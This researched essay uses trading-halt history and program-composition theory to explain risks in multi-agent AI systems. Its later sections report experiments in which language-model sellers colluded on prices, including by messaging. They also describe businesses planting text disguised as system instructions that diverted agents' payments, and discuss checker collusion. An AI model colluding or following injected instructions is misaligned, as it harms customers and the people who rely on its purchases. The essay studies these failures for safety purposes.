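The single-stock halts that US exchanges introduced in 2010 stopped trading in a share after its price had moved too far and some trades had already gone through at bad prices. BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound* gives the example of Progress Energy, whose shares fell about 90% in less than a second that year. Some sold for $4.57, down from about $44.57, before a circuit breaker stopped trading.

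In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which took effect in 2013 and became permanent in 2019. It sets a band around recent prices and prevents trades outside it, so a brief price spike doesn't have to stop trading.

The LULD Plan, the official website for the rule, explains how it works. Suppose trades in an S&P 500 company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes:

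1. The systems that combine price data from all the exchanges use this average as the reference price. They replace it only when a new average differs by at least 1%, and at most every 30 seconds.
2. They add and subtract 5% to get a band from $23.75 to $26.25. The band is 10% for most smaller companies, and wider still for shares priced at $3 or less.
3. Heavy selling pushes the best offer down to $23.75. The share enters a "limit state", in which it can still trade, but not below $23.75.
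4. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues as usual.
5. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies everywhere. It can extend the pause by another five minutes, and it then reopens trading, normally with an auction.

Bids below the price band stay visible, but nobody can sell at those prices. A 5% band would have blocked any sale of Accenture shares below roughly $28.50 when bids for them fell from about $30 to one cent in 2010.

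The band follows the price, so it stops sudden moves but not gradual ones. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays within about 3.5% of its reference price, so it can lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without touching a 5% band.

The Limit Up-Limit Down rule has had mixed results. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) compares it with the earlier halts. Under the rule, pauses became less frequent in the larger, more heavily traded securities and more frequent in the rest. The number of clearly erroneous trades that exchanges cancelled did not fall, although the rule was meant to prevent such trades. Market conditions may have differed between the two periods, so the comparison cannot isolate the rule's effect.

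Small crashes may not reach the thresholds that halt trading. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found 148 flash crashes in 37 large French stocks during 2013, none of which triggered the exchange's price limits or halts. In one, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered. A threshold low enough to stop that fall would also stop trading on many ordinary days.

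### 24 August 2015

US share prices were falling sharply before the market opened on Monday 24 August 2015. The E-mini reached its limit of 5% below Friday's close, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The S&P 500 fund SPY opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and had risen above its opening price by 9:40.

Limit up-limit down triggered 1,278 halts that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that is mostly ETFs. 80% of all exchange-traded products had no halts.

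As in the Flash Crash, ETF market makers lacked reliable prices for many of the shares their funds held. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 listings, according to the SEC staff's summary of the day, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Other exchanges were already trading those shares, but with few orders. SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media that such disorder can disrupt the arbitrage between a fund and its holdings.

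Late openings are only part of the explanation. The Nasdaq-100 fund QQQ was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Three large ETFs that track the S&P 500 also behaved very differently from one another. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that two of them, SPY and Vanguard's VOO, stayed close to the E-mini's price, with bid-ask spreads about six times their usual size. Trading in the third, IVV, halted twice, and between the halts its spread reached more than 250 times the average.

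The halts may have made IVV's problems worse, because a market maker takes more risk when another halt could stop it from selling what it has just bought. But an ETF with few buyers is also more likely to be halted. Among 462 ETFs in the same analysis, one of the 48 most heavily traded was halted, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded.

A price band can also slow a recovery. For example, a hypothetical ETF holds shares worth $100, but panic selling causes a halt and it reopens at $80. With a 10% band around that price, it cannot trade above $88. If it halts again and reopens at $88, the new ceiling is $96.80, still below the value of its shares.

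A reopening auction could take the price straight back to $100, but only if enough informed buyers take part. Market makers who cannot value the fund's holdings have little reason to do so.

The market-wide circuit breaker, which stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, did not trigger. For NYSE shares that had not yet opened, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. At current prices, the shares SPY held were down 8%. Stale data therefore prevented a halt, though a halt might have done more harm than good, since prices soon recovered.

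In October 2023 the exchanges proposed reducing the band to 5% for nearly all the ETFs that still had a 10% band. Jarkowski (2023), in *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, acknowledges that the exchanges had to respond quickly to the Flash Crash and so had not properly studied the original cut-off between the 5% and 10% groups. In 2021, quotes for ordinary ETFs with the 10% band were slightly less volatile on average than quotes for company shares with the 5% band. A narrower band would prevent more bad trades, but it could also cause more halts while prices are recovering.

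### The sterling crash of October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds, then regained most of the loss within ten minutes. The crash shows what can happen when one market halts and a closely linked one keeps trading.

Sterling futures trade on an exchange, which paused trading in them automatically. Most currency trading takes place in the spot market, where traders exchange currencies at the current price. They do this on many platforms and directly with banks, so no single exchange could pause all spot trading.

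The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) investigated and blamed a combination of causes, including heavy selling at a quiet time of day. According to its report, as quoted in The Independent, the futures halt and a shortage of orders on the main spot platform encouraged "further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data from those venues". Some spot market makers probably used futures prices as a guide, so the halt gave them a reason to stop trading too.

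*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) tests how much of the pound's fall the selling could explain, using data from a platform that handles 5–10% of spot trading between the pound and the dollar. Past trading suggested that the observed sell orders would lower the price by 1.03% to 2.87%. The pound fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which is within that range. Two seconds later there were almost no orders to buy, and selling alone could not explain the size of the fall that followed.

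The lack of buyers is consistent with the BIS account, but the staff on duty at some banks at that hour had lower risk limits and may have withdrawn even without the futures halt. Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much weight to give each explanation.

The five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 came just before prices steadied, so a futures halt does not always drain liquidity from linked markets. Share halts also seem to disrupt other markets less. According to an analysis quoted in Markets Media, when the London Stock Exchange halts a share and holds an auction, trading on other British venues largely stops too, then returns to normal fairly quickly on all venues. The other venues are not required to stop, but their traders mostly wait for the auction price. In 2016, by contrast, sterling's spot price kept falling while the futures halt left some traders without one of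 the prices they used as a guide.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trader who needs to sell today may sell early if a halt looks likely. If enough traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model of market-wide trading halts. In the model, prices become much more volatile and trading surges as the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt. They report that market data support the model.

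In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading at its first level and closed the market for the day at its second. Both levels triggered twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system. China also limits how far each share's price can move in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that prices near their daily ceiling accelerated towards it, and that by one measure this effect was six times as strong when the market was close to a halt. This result comes from a small group of shares that were rising while the market fell sharply, so it is not direct evidence of a rush to sell.

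The best evidence against the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt, comes from Europe. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short halts on two major exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold for a halt, and falling prices even began to reverse. The pattern was the same whether or not traders knew where the threshold was.

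Other studies have found mixed patterns. *The magnet effect of price limits* looked at daily limits in Taiwan and found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine market-wide halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as they neared the limit, but in most cases trading volume fell, which does not look like a rush to trade before the halt.

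The length and scope of a halt may explain some of the disagreement. Being unable to sell anything for the rest of the day can hurt a trader much more than waiting a few minutes for an auction in one share. A price that reaches a threshold was also probably moving fast towards it already, so faster price moves before a halt are weak evidence that the threshold caused them. The magnet effect seems a reasonable worry for long market-wide halts, but not a strong argument against short halts in single shares.

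### Where halts cannot reach

A halt needs a venue that can stop trading, a reference price to measure price moves against, and an authority whose decision everyone must follow. US shares have all three for only part of the day, because limit up-limit down price bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. As exchanges prepare to trade overnight, MEMX asked its members in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) whether the bands should cover those hours too.

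Amazon runs the site and can remove any listing, but it may not have a useful reference price. A price band based on recent sales would have been little use for *The Making of a Fly*, because the only prices for new copies came from the two programs. The price of used copies, about $35, would have been a better guide, but Amazon would have had to decide in advance that they were a fair comparison.

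Private markets often have no central venue. Adrian warned the European Central Bank's forum in June 2026 that AI could bring fast automated trading to these markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. He said these tools had helped to contain stress in heavily traded markets.

At the same forum, Breeden asked whether AI trading needs its own safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank of England and its partners were considering guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. They had not decided to build any. The Financial Policy Committee's November warning about agents makes the question more pressing.

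A kill switch for AI agents alone would work only if their orders could be identified, and it would also remove any agents that were buying. In the earlier example, each sale lowers the price by 1% while all five market makers are active. If AI agents ran three of them and a regulator switched those off, each sale would lower the price by 2.5%. Stopping all trading would avoid that problem because the sellers would have to stop too, but it would require somebody with the power to stop everyone.

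## When the safety of the parts carries over to the whole

Circuit breakers and kill switches interrupt a failure that has already begun. A regulator would rather know in advance that a group of programs is safe, and the easiest way to find out would be to check each program on its own. Whether that is enough depends on which property the regulator is checking.

A limit on what a program itself does still holds when other programs arrive. A program that never sends an order for more than 500 contracts will not send a larger one because a thousand others have joined the market. But a limit in dollars, unlike one in contracts, depends on outside price data. Citigroup's $100 million limit on a basket of shares was little help in 2022 because a data feed was down.

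Limits on totals, prices and loops are less dependable:

| What each of 20 programs guarantees | What follows for all 20 together |
|---|---|
| It never sends an order for more than 500 contracts | None of their orders is for more than 500 contracts |
| It never holds more than 3,000 contracts | They never hold more than 60,000 contracts |
| Its own sales never lower the price by more than 1% a minute | They could lower the price by about 20% a minute, or more if buyers withdraw |
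| It always prices its product just below a rival's | Nothing about how high the prices are |

In the second row, the individual limits produce a limit on the total, but it may be too high to help. If all 20 traders each hold 3,000 contracts and sell at once, they will be trying to sell 60,000 contracts in a market that may have bids for only 10,000. To rule that out, each limit would have to be 500 contracts, or 250 if another 20 traders joined. Market depth can also change, because some of the bids may belong to the same traders, who would cancel them before selling.

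*Examples of Program Composition Illustrating the Use of Universal Properties* (Charpentier and Chandy, 1999) uses a theory that distinguishes two kinds of property that carry over. The whole has a universal property if every part has it, and an existential property if at least one part has it. The limit on order size is universal. The property that a share always has a bid is existential, because one trader who always bids is enough. On 6 May 2010, placeholder quotes kept a bid on Accenture even at the worst moment, but that bid was one cent, so a useful version of the property would have to include a price.

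Sometimes no part's specification includes the property that would make the whole safe. Charpentier and Chandy note that somebody then has to construct it, which often takes creativity. The 20 traders' programs could add their sales to a shared counter and make no sale that would take the total above 10,000. Each program would have to check and update the counter in a single step, because otherwise two programs could both read 9,999 and both sell. This rule would work for any number of traders, but their owners would have to agree on it, and owners who deploy their programs independently have made no such agreement.

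### Promises that depend on the surroundings

Most programs can promise something useful only if their surroundings cooperate. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, give the example of a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and may behave bizarrely if the voltage is halfway between. Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with this by splitting a specification in two. The guarantee is what the part will do, and the assumption is what its surroundings must do first. To show that a group of parts has some property, one has to show that:

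1. Each part keeps its guarantee as long as its assumption holds.
2. Each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees, together with anything known about the world outside the group.
3. The guarantees together imply the property.

The second step is called discharging the assumptions, and the market cases fail at this step. An assumption does not force anyone to satisfy it. Abadi and Lamport point out that a keyboard's designer can assume that users never press two keys at once, but the keyboard cannot stop them from doing so. In the Flash Crash, the fund's program relied on large quantities being easy to sell whenever volume was heavy, but no other trader had promised to make this true.

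Showing that each program's assumptions hold can also involve circular reasoning, since the first program may rely on the second while the second relies on the first. Such reasoning is sometimes valid. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, describe two programs, one of which controls a number c and the other a number d. Both numbers start at 0, and each program repeatedly copies the other's number. The first program can guarantee that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second can guarantee that d is always 0 if c is. Together they keep both numbers at 0.

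The reasoning fails if "eventually becomes 1" replaces "is always 0". The first program can guarantee that c eventually becomes 1 if d does, because it copies d. The second can guarantee that d eventually becomes 1 if c does. But both numbers stay at 0 forever.

The two cases differ because a guarantee that c stays at 0 fails at a definite moment, when c first changes. Neither program can be the first to break its guarantee, because its assumption would still hold at that moment. A guarantee that something will eventually happen has no such moment of failure, so each program can wait for the other indefinitely. Computer scientists call the first kind a safety property (something bad never happens) and the second a liveness property (something good eventually happens). The main condition in Abadi and Lamport's 1993 theorem is that the assumptions must be safety properties, though the guarantees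 may include liveness.

Two market makers can get stuck in the same way. Suppose each promises to keep bidding as long as the other does. If both are bidding at the start and both keep their promises, neither can be the first to stop. Then a sharp fall in prices, which neither promise covered, makes both pause. Each now promises to return eventually, provided the other does. Both keep this promise even if neither ever returns. An exchange's reopening auction helps by setting a time for everyone to return together, although it cannot make anyone bid.

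### What the booksellers could have promised

Profnath's rule for pricing *The Making of a Fly* was, in effect, to stay just below its rival's price. Its program followed that rule at every step as the price climbed to $23.7 million.

Assume-guarantee reasoning shows why the safety of each pricing rule did not carry over to the pair. Suppose that any price up to $200 counts as reasonable. Profnath's rule guarantees a price of at most $199.66 if bordeebook charges no more than $200. Bordeebook's rule guarantees a price of at most $200, but only if profnath charges no more than $157.40. Both guarantees are true, but profnath's limit of $199.66 does not satisfy bordeebook's assumption of $157.40, so together they do not show that prices will stay reasonable. The same gap appears with any other ceiling because the loop gain is above 1.

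If profnath's program capped its price at $150, profnath could guarantee that limit without assuming anything about bordeebook, and bordeebook's price would never exceed $190.59. Guarantees that need no assumptions are especially valuable when programs have different owners, because the owners can rely on them without inspecting each other's programs. But not every owner can afford to make one. A seller loses little by capping a price, whereas a market maker that promised to keep bidding whatever happened could lose all its money.

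### Telephone features that undo each other

Telephone engineers faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s, as computerised exchanges made it easy to add services such as call waiting and call forwarding. They named it the feature interaction problem. Suppose Ann has call screening, which stops anyone from using her phone to call a certain premium-rate number. Bob uses call forwarding to send his calls to that number. If a visitor dials Bob from Ann's phone, the network connects the call to the premium-rate line.

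Both features met their specifications. Screening checked the number the visitor dialled, which was Bob's, and forwarding sent the call where Bob had asked. But "this phone cannot call that number" could refer to the number dialled or the number reached. Without call forwarding, they are the same, so the designer of the screening feature had no reason to choose between them.

The phone company can fix this by making the screening feature check where a call will end up, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 100 features form 4,950, and some problems arise only when three features interact. A company that runs all the features can at least test the pairs and decide which feature takes priority. Both tasks are harder when different companies supply the features, and in a market the combinations also change whenever a trader starts using a new program.

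### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A test tries some of the inputs a program might receive, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

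Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. Each proof shows that the test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 MB.

The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, far more than people could review. They don't need to, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are therefore an especially good use of language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof a model makes up. OpenNET also reports that, during this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

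These proofs provide guarantees only under explicit assumptions. Each program must run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), include all the code it needs in one file, and have a fixed amount of memory. The processor and the Linux operating system must behave as they do in the mathematical model. If a larger program calls one of the libraries from two threads at once, it breaks the single-thread assumption and the proof no longer applies. OpenNET also notes that the proofs do not cover faults in real hardware.

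Some of these assumptions are becoming less restrictive. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V, a type of processor less common than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering the behaviour of an entire x86 program running on Linux, though it is still about one program.

A proof of this kind could have prevented a failure like Knight's. It would have needed to show that the router's child orders never add up to more than the parent order. Power Peg, the old function that had lost its counter, could not have met this condition. But a proof covers only the code it was written for. If Knight had proved this for its new code, the eighth server would still have been running the old code, so Knight would also have needed to check that all eight servers were running the proven code.

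A proof that neither bookseller's program could crash would have been correct but irrelevant. Once its program had a cap, Profnath could have proved that its price would never exceed $200, but only if somebody had thought to ask for that property. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part will be specifying what to prove. Separate ownership adds another obstacle, because a proof about the whole market would need every owner's program, or at least a guarantee from each owner.

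### Perrow's normal accidents

Accident researchers usually start with the whole system. Darius and colleagues justify this by arguing that good or bad behaviour by the parts does not always produce an outcome of the same kind. For example, if a bug had kept one market maker's program bidding on 6 May 2010 when its specification required it to pause, the bug would have helped the market.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential theory of such accidents after studying the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have two features:

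- **Complex interactions** are sequences of events that nobody planned, and that the people in charge cannot see or understand at the time.
- **Tight coupling** means that one part's output goes straight into another with little slack, so people have no time to step in.

Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since it can make the system more complex and its operators overconfident.

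Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, apply the theory to markets, drawing on 189 interviews with people who work in or around them. They classify the Flash Crash as a normal accident. US shares trade on 13 exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and the fastest programs react to a change in the order book within millionths of a second or less. The programs' automatic pauses were the kind of safety device Perrow had warned about, because they reduced market depth.

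The description fits, but markets are complex and tightly coupled every day and seldom crash on that scale. Min and Borch cite research that counted about 14 smaller flash crashes in US markets on an average trading day, which supports the idea that such events are routine, though most go largely unnoticed. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for identifying which systems deserve concern than for predicting when one will fail or how badly.

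The biology book fits the theory poorly. The interaction was hidden from both sellers, but the coupling was loose, because each program changed its price only about once a day. People had weeks to intervene, but nobody was monitoring the prices. Tight coupling affects whether people can stop a spiral in time, but a feedback loop can grow without it.

### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the people with the most expertise lead in an emergency.

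Min and Borch found similar habits at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff whose programs use machine learning. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler used to monitor its trading in the US. The network provider had laid the cables far apart so that they would not fail together. The trading program, on a server near Chicago, was still working. Staff switched to a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill switch.

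Tyler's decision took almost 30 minutes, two-thirds of the time that Knight's router was out of control. Min and Borch think that staff would have acted faster if the trading itself had failed, but they conclude that good organisation needs the support of automatic controls. Tyler agreed to be named and hoped to set a standard for the industry, so it had reason to present itself well. The researchers checked its staff's accounts against internal documents and their own observations, which makes the story credible. But they say that Tyler had probably gone further than most trading firms.

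A more basic difficulty is that a firm can be reliable in ways that harm everyone else. Tyler lost little by disconnecting, but if many firms had depended on the same cables and followed the same policy, the market would have lost all their bids at once. Min and Borch make this argument about the pauses and stop-loss orders of 2010, which were prudent for each firm but destabilising when many firms used them at once. They therefore recommend market-wide measures as well as better-run firms.

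One of their suggestions is to make market makers stay when prices fall. Existing duties were weak. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives, such as futures and options, to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement but waived it in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility. In assume-guarantee terms, CME Amsterdam's market makers guaranteed their presence on the assumption that the market was fairly calm, so nobody could use that guarantee to show that a falling market would still have buyers.

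### Safety as a control problem

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system. In her view, accidents happen because nothing enforces the constraints that keep the system safe. The controllers can be people, programs, companies or regulators. Each acts on a model of the system, and if that model is wrong, the controller can do harm while working as intended.

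Several of the market failures fit this description. Knight's staff thought the new code was causing the flood of orders, so they removed it, which spread the fault to seven more servers. On 24 August 2015 the market-wide circuit breaker relied on an index that was partly out of date. The biology book's price had no controller. Amazon could have enforced a constraint on prices, but it apparently had none that covered a slow climb.

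Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about whether people can prevent such accidents. Perrow thought society should abandon technologies whose risks outweigh their benefits, and called for the closure of every nuclear plant in the United States. High-reliability researchers answer that good management has prevented disasters in dangerous work for long periods. Min and Borch point out that most of these researchers' examples are public bodies with little competition, unlike trading firms.

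In 2009 Leveson and three colleagues criticised both sides for confusing reliability with safety, and found one side too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. The Flash Crash supports the first criticism, because the firms' pauses worked reliably but made the market less safe. Leveson instead proposes changing the design of the whole system, for instance by adding slack where parts are too tightly coupled. A five-second halt in futures trading adds a little slack of this kind.

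How much can be prevented seems to depend on who controls the parts. Knight and Citigroup each owned every system involved in their own failures, so the methods of high-reliability organisations could plausibly have prevented both. The systems that trade US shares have many owners, but regulators and exchanges can change the trading rules, as they did after 2010. Perrow's warning still applies to those changes, since the new trading halts may have made some ETFs harder to trade in August 2015. In the currency market of October 2016, no authority could pause all spot trading in the pound, so nobody could apply Leveson's approach, and Perrow's pessimism was more accurate.

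## What the market cases imply for many narrow AI systems acting together

After the Flash Crash, regulators could change the rules for trading US shares. A collection of AI programs may have no one who can change its rules, which matters for a proposal to make advanced AI safer by dividing its work among many limited systems. Drexler (2019) set out the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He said in an EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), that he had already presented the ideas at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind.

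### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In Drexler's account, companies build AI systems to provide services, such as translating documents. As they automate more of their own research, developing new services becomes one of those services. Customers could then get almost any task done, even if no single system could do everything. Drexler calls the full collection comprehensive AI services. He thinks studies of very advanced AI have misdescribed how AI develops by typically picturing a single mind-like agent that acts to achieve its goals, which researchers call an AGI agent (from "artificial general intelligence").

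Suppose a town wants a bridge. One service draws up designs, a second estimates their cost, a third looks for faults, and the town's engineers choose among the results. Each service may be far better at its job than any person, but none needs to plan for anything beyond the bridge.

Drexler argues that this arrangement can be safe partly because even a highly capable service can have a bounded goal, and intensive training for one job can constrain its behaviour. A service can also know a great deal about the world, as a good translation system must, without having wider aims. A group of such services need not behave like one agent with one goal, even if each is rational. People can also have services check one another, and Drexler argues that collusion among the checkers would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

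Drexler adds that AGI agents offer no compelling value, because services could do the same work. This is the least convincing step in his argument, because a person who just wants more money has good reason to want an agent that pursues profit in any way it can, with little supervision. Many of today's AI products also fall between his two categories, because a company gives a narrow job to a general-purpose model that could do much else.

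### Hazards between the services

Even if every service is as safe as Drexler expects, their interactions can create hazards. In the bridge example, suppose the fault-finding service flags any design that uses at least 5% less steel than the last one it passed. The design service learns to save money by removing 1% of the steel each time. After 50 designs, the bridge has about 40% less steel and the fault-finding service has issued no warnings. Similarly, a share price can fall a long way without triggering a price band if it falls slowly.

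Drexler does not deny that such problems exist. One chapter of his report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and these risks include services that help criminals, services that people find addictive, and a collection of services that begins to act like an agent. Drexler writes that the conditions for avoiding this last outcome need further study. He also says that the services approach reduces the problem of controlling AGI agents but does not solve it. So he claims only that services are safer than a single general agent.

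The market cases support part of this argument. Nobody has suggested that the programs in the Flash Crash were acting as one agent with a plan, and the harm did not require one. A world of bounded services could avoid the danger of one powerful system working against its makers and still have crashes, price spirals and quiet overcharging.

Drexler's answer on collusion also depends on somebody choosing the services. A person who assembles a panel of checkers can pick systems that differ from one another. Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments suggest that this would help, since language models overcharged less when the sellers differed in patience or data. But in a market, no one person picks all the systems. German petrol stations and their brands, for example, chose their own pricing software.

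*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) starts from a picture similar to Drexler's but treats it as more dangerous. General ability could first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. Safety tests that examine one agent at a time would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in controlled markets, wholly or partly sealed off from the ordinary economy, with audits, reputation systems and human oversight. These markets would have an authority able to stop all the agents at once, which the currency market lacked during the sterling crash of 2016.

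### What AI systems share with trading programs

The comparison with markets rests mainly on speed, on signals that work like prices, and on separate ownership. Each carries over only in part.

Some trading programs react within millionths of a second, whereas a language model usually needs seconds to compose a message. Slower reactions give people more time to step in, which lowers the risk of a sudden crash but does little to prevent gradual failures such as the booksellers' price spiral.

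Prices carry feedback loops easily because a program can multiply any number it receives. AI services often send each other text, plans or computer code, which have no obvious multiplier, so a runaway spiral is less likely. The lack of a number also makes some safeguards harder to build. An exchange can halt trading after a 5% fall, but there is no standard measure of how far a chain of written plans has drifted. The market cases are a closer guide where AI systems send each other numbers, such as bids, rankings or estimates of demand.

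Interacting AI services could have one owner or several. A company that runs all its own services is like Knight or Citigroup and can test the whole chain before using it, while services with different owners are like the two booksellers. Companies are now preparing for agents that deal with other companies' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's standards for letting such agents communicate and make payments. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop the payment standard.

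### How AI agents differ

The booksellers' programs would have kept multiplying each other's prices indefinitely. An AI agent can change its approach when the results look wrong, which makes such crude loops less likely. This ability also makes testing an agent less informative, because the agent may behave differently once it has learned from the market. Adaptation makes the problem worse if high prices or cautious trading are profitable for everyone who uses them, as in the experiments on collusion, because an agent adapts to whatever rewards its owner.

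AI agents can also exchange messages. Firms trading with Knight could not tell whether its orders came from a faulty router or an eager buyer, whereas an agent could ask. But those firms were often profiting from the mistake, so they had little reason to ask.

Messages also create new dangers. An attacker can give a language model a new task by hiding instructions in text that the model reads, which is known as prompt injection, whereas a false price can only mislead a pricing program. Agents can also use messages to agree on prices, as some did in the Andon Labs test. Unlike tacit collusion, this produces messages that investigators could read if somebody kept them. On balance, messages probably raise the risk, because manipulation and collusion have already worked in experiments, while nobody has tested whether agents would use messages to prevent a crash.

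A language model can recognise that a textbook about flies is not worth millions of dollars. This ability should lower the risk of absurd prices, much as a price cap would, but it would not help with a petrol price that is too high yet looks normal. In some situations, recognising that something is wrong can even add to the danger, as on 6 May 2010, when many trading firms noticed that prices looked strange and stopped buying.

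AI agents also fail less predictably, which raises the risk. Anyone who knew the booksellers' rules could calculate what would happen next, but a language model has no such rules. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, a small change in the instructions led to considerably higher prices.

Many firms build agents on the same few base models. This also raises the risk of systemic failure, because the agents' mistakes are more likely to coincide.

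### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Experiments can show which of these differences matter. Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some AI agents buy and others sell. In its larger version, 100 assistant agents each shop for one customer and 300 service agents each represent one business. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants in some runs and contractors in others. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

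A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant does not know at first which restaurants have all three, so it has to ask. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as follows:

customer's gain = value of the order − price paid

The value to the customer is twice the average price of the dishes if the restaurant meets every requirement, and zero otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at the right restaurant gains $12. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant without the required live music loses $9.

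The agents did fairly well overall. With an ordinary search tool, models from the leading companies did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. These results are evidence that a market full of AI agents does not fail by default, and that conversation between agents can help customers.

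The problems came from how assistants chose among offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers more than the others, chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third only 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first generally gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-5's predecessor GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations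 fill an assistant's working memory and bring in more poor offers early, which the assistant then tends to accept.

In another test, some businesses tried to cheat. Their descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or text disguised as instructions from the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The false instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the cheating business. The difference between models suggests that this weakness is not permanent. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

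Most of these failures began with a single agent's weakness. The pricing experiments are different, because the harm came from how the sellers responded to one another:

| What happened | Where the failure began |
|---|---|
| Assistants accepted the first offer | One agent, which did not compare prices as its instructions required |
| Longer lists led to worse purchases | Mostly one agent, with early poor offers adding to the problem |
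| False instructions diverted payments | One agent, which a dishonest business exploited |
| One model bought far too much or never paid | One agent, Qwen3-14B, which sometimes criticised its own mistakes while making them |
| Language models kept prices high without communicating | Interaction between sellers |
| Language models used messages to collude | Interaction between sellers |

A weakness in one agent can still lead to an interaction failure once others adapt to it. Suppose two restaurants share 100 orders a day and earn $5 on each. If they reply equally fast, each earns $250. If one replies faster, it gets 90 of the orders. A faster system costs $150 a day. A restaurant that buys one alone earns $300 and leaves its rival with $50, so the rival buys one too. Each then earns $100, and customers get the same food as before.

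Bansal and colleagues expect an arms race of this kind but could not observe one, because neither the assistants nor the businesses learned from earlier purchases. Their experiment therefore leaves out the way algorithms repeatedly react to each other, which drove the book's price and may have sped up selling in the Flash Crash. They attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. The experiment is better evidence about how well agents shop than about whether a market of agents is stable.

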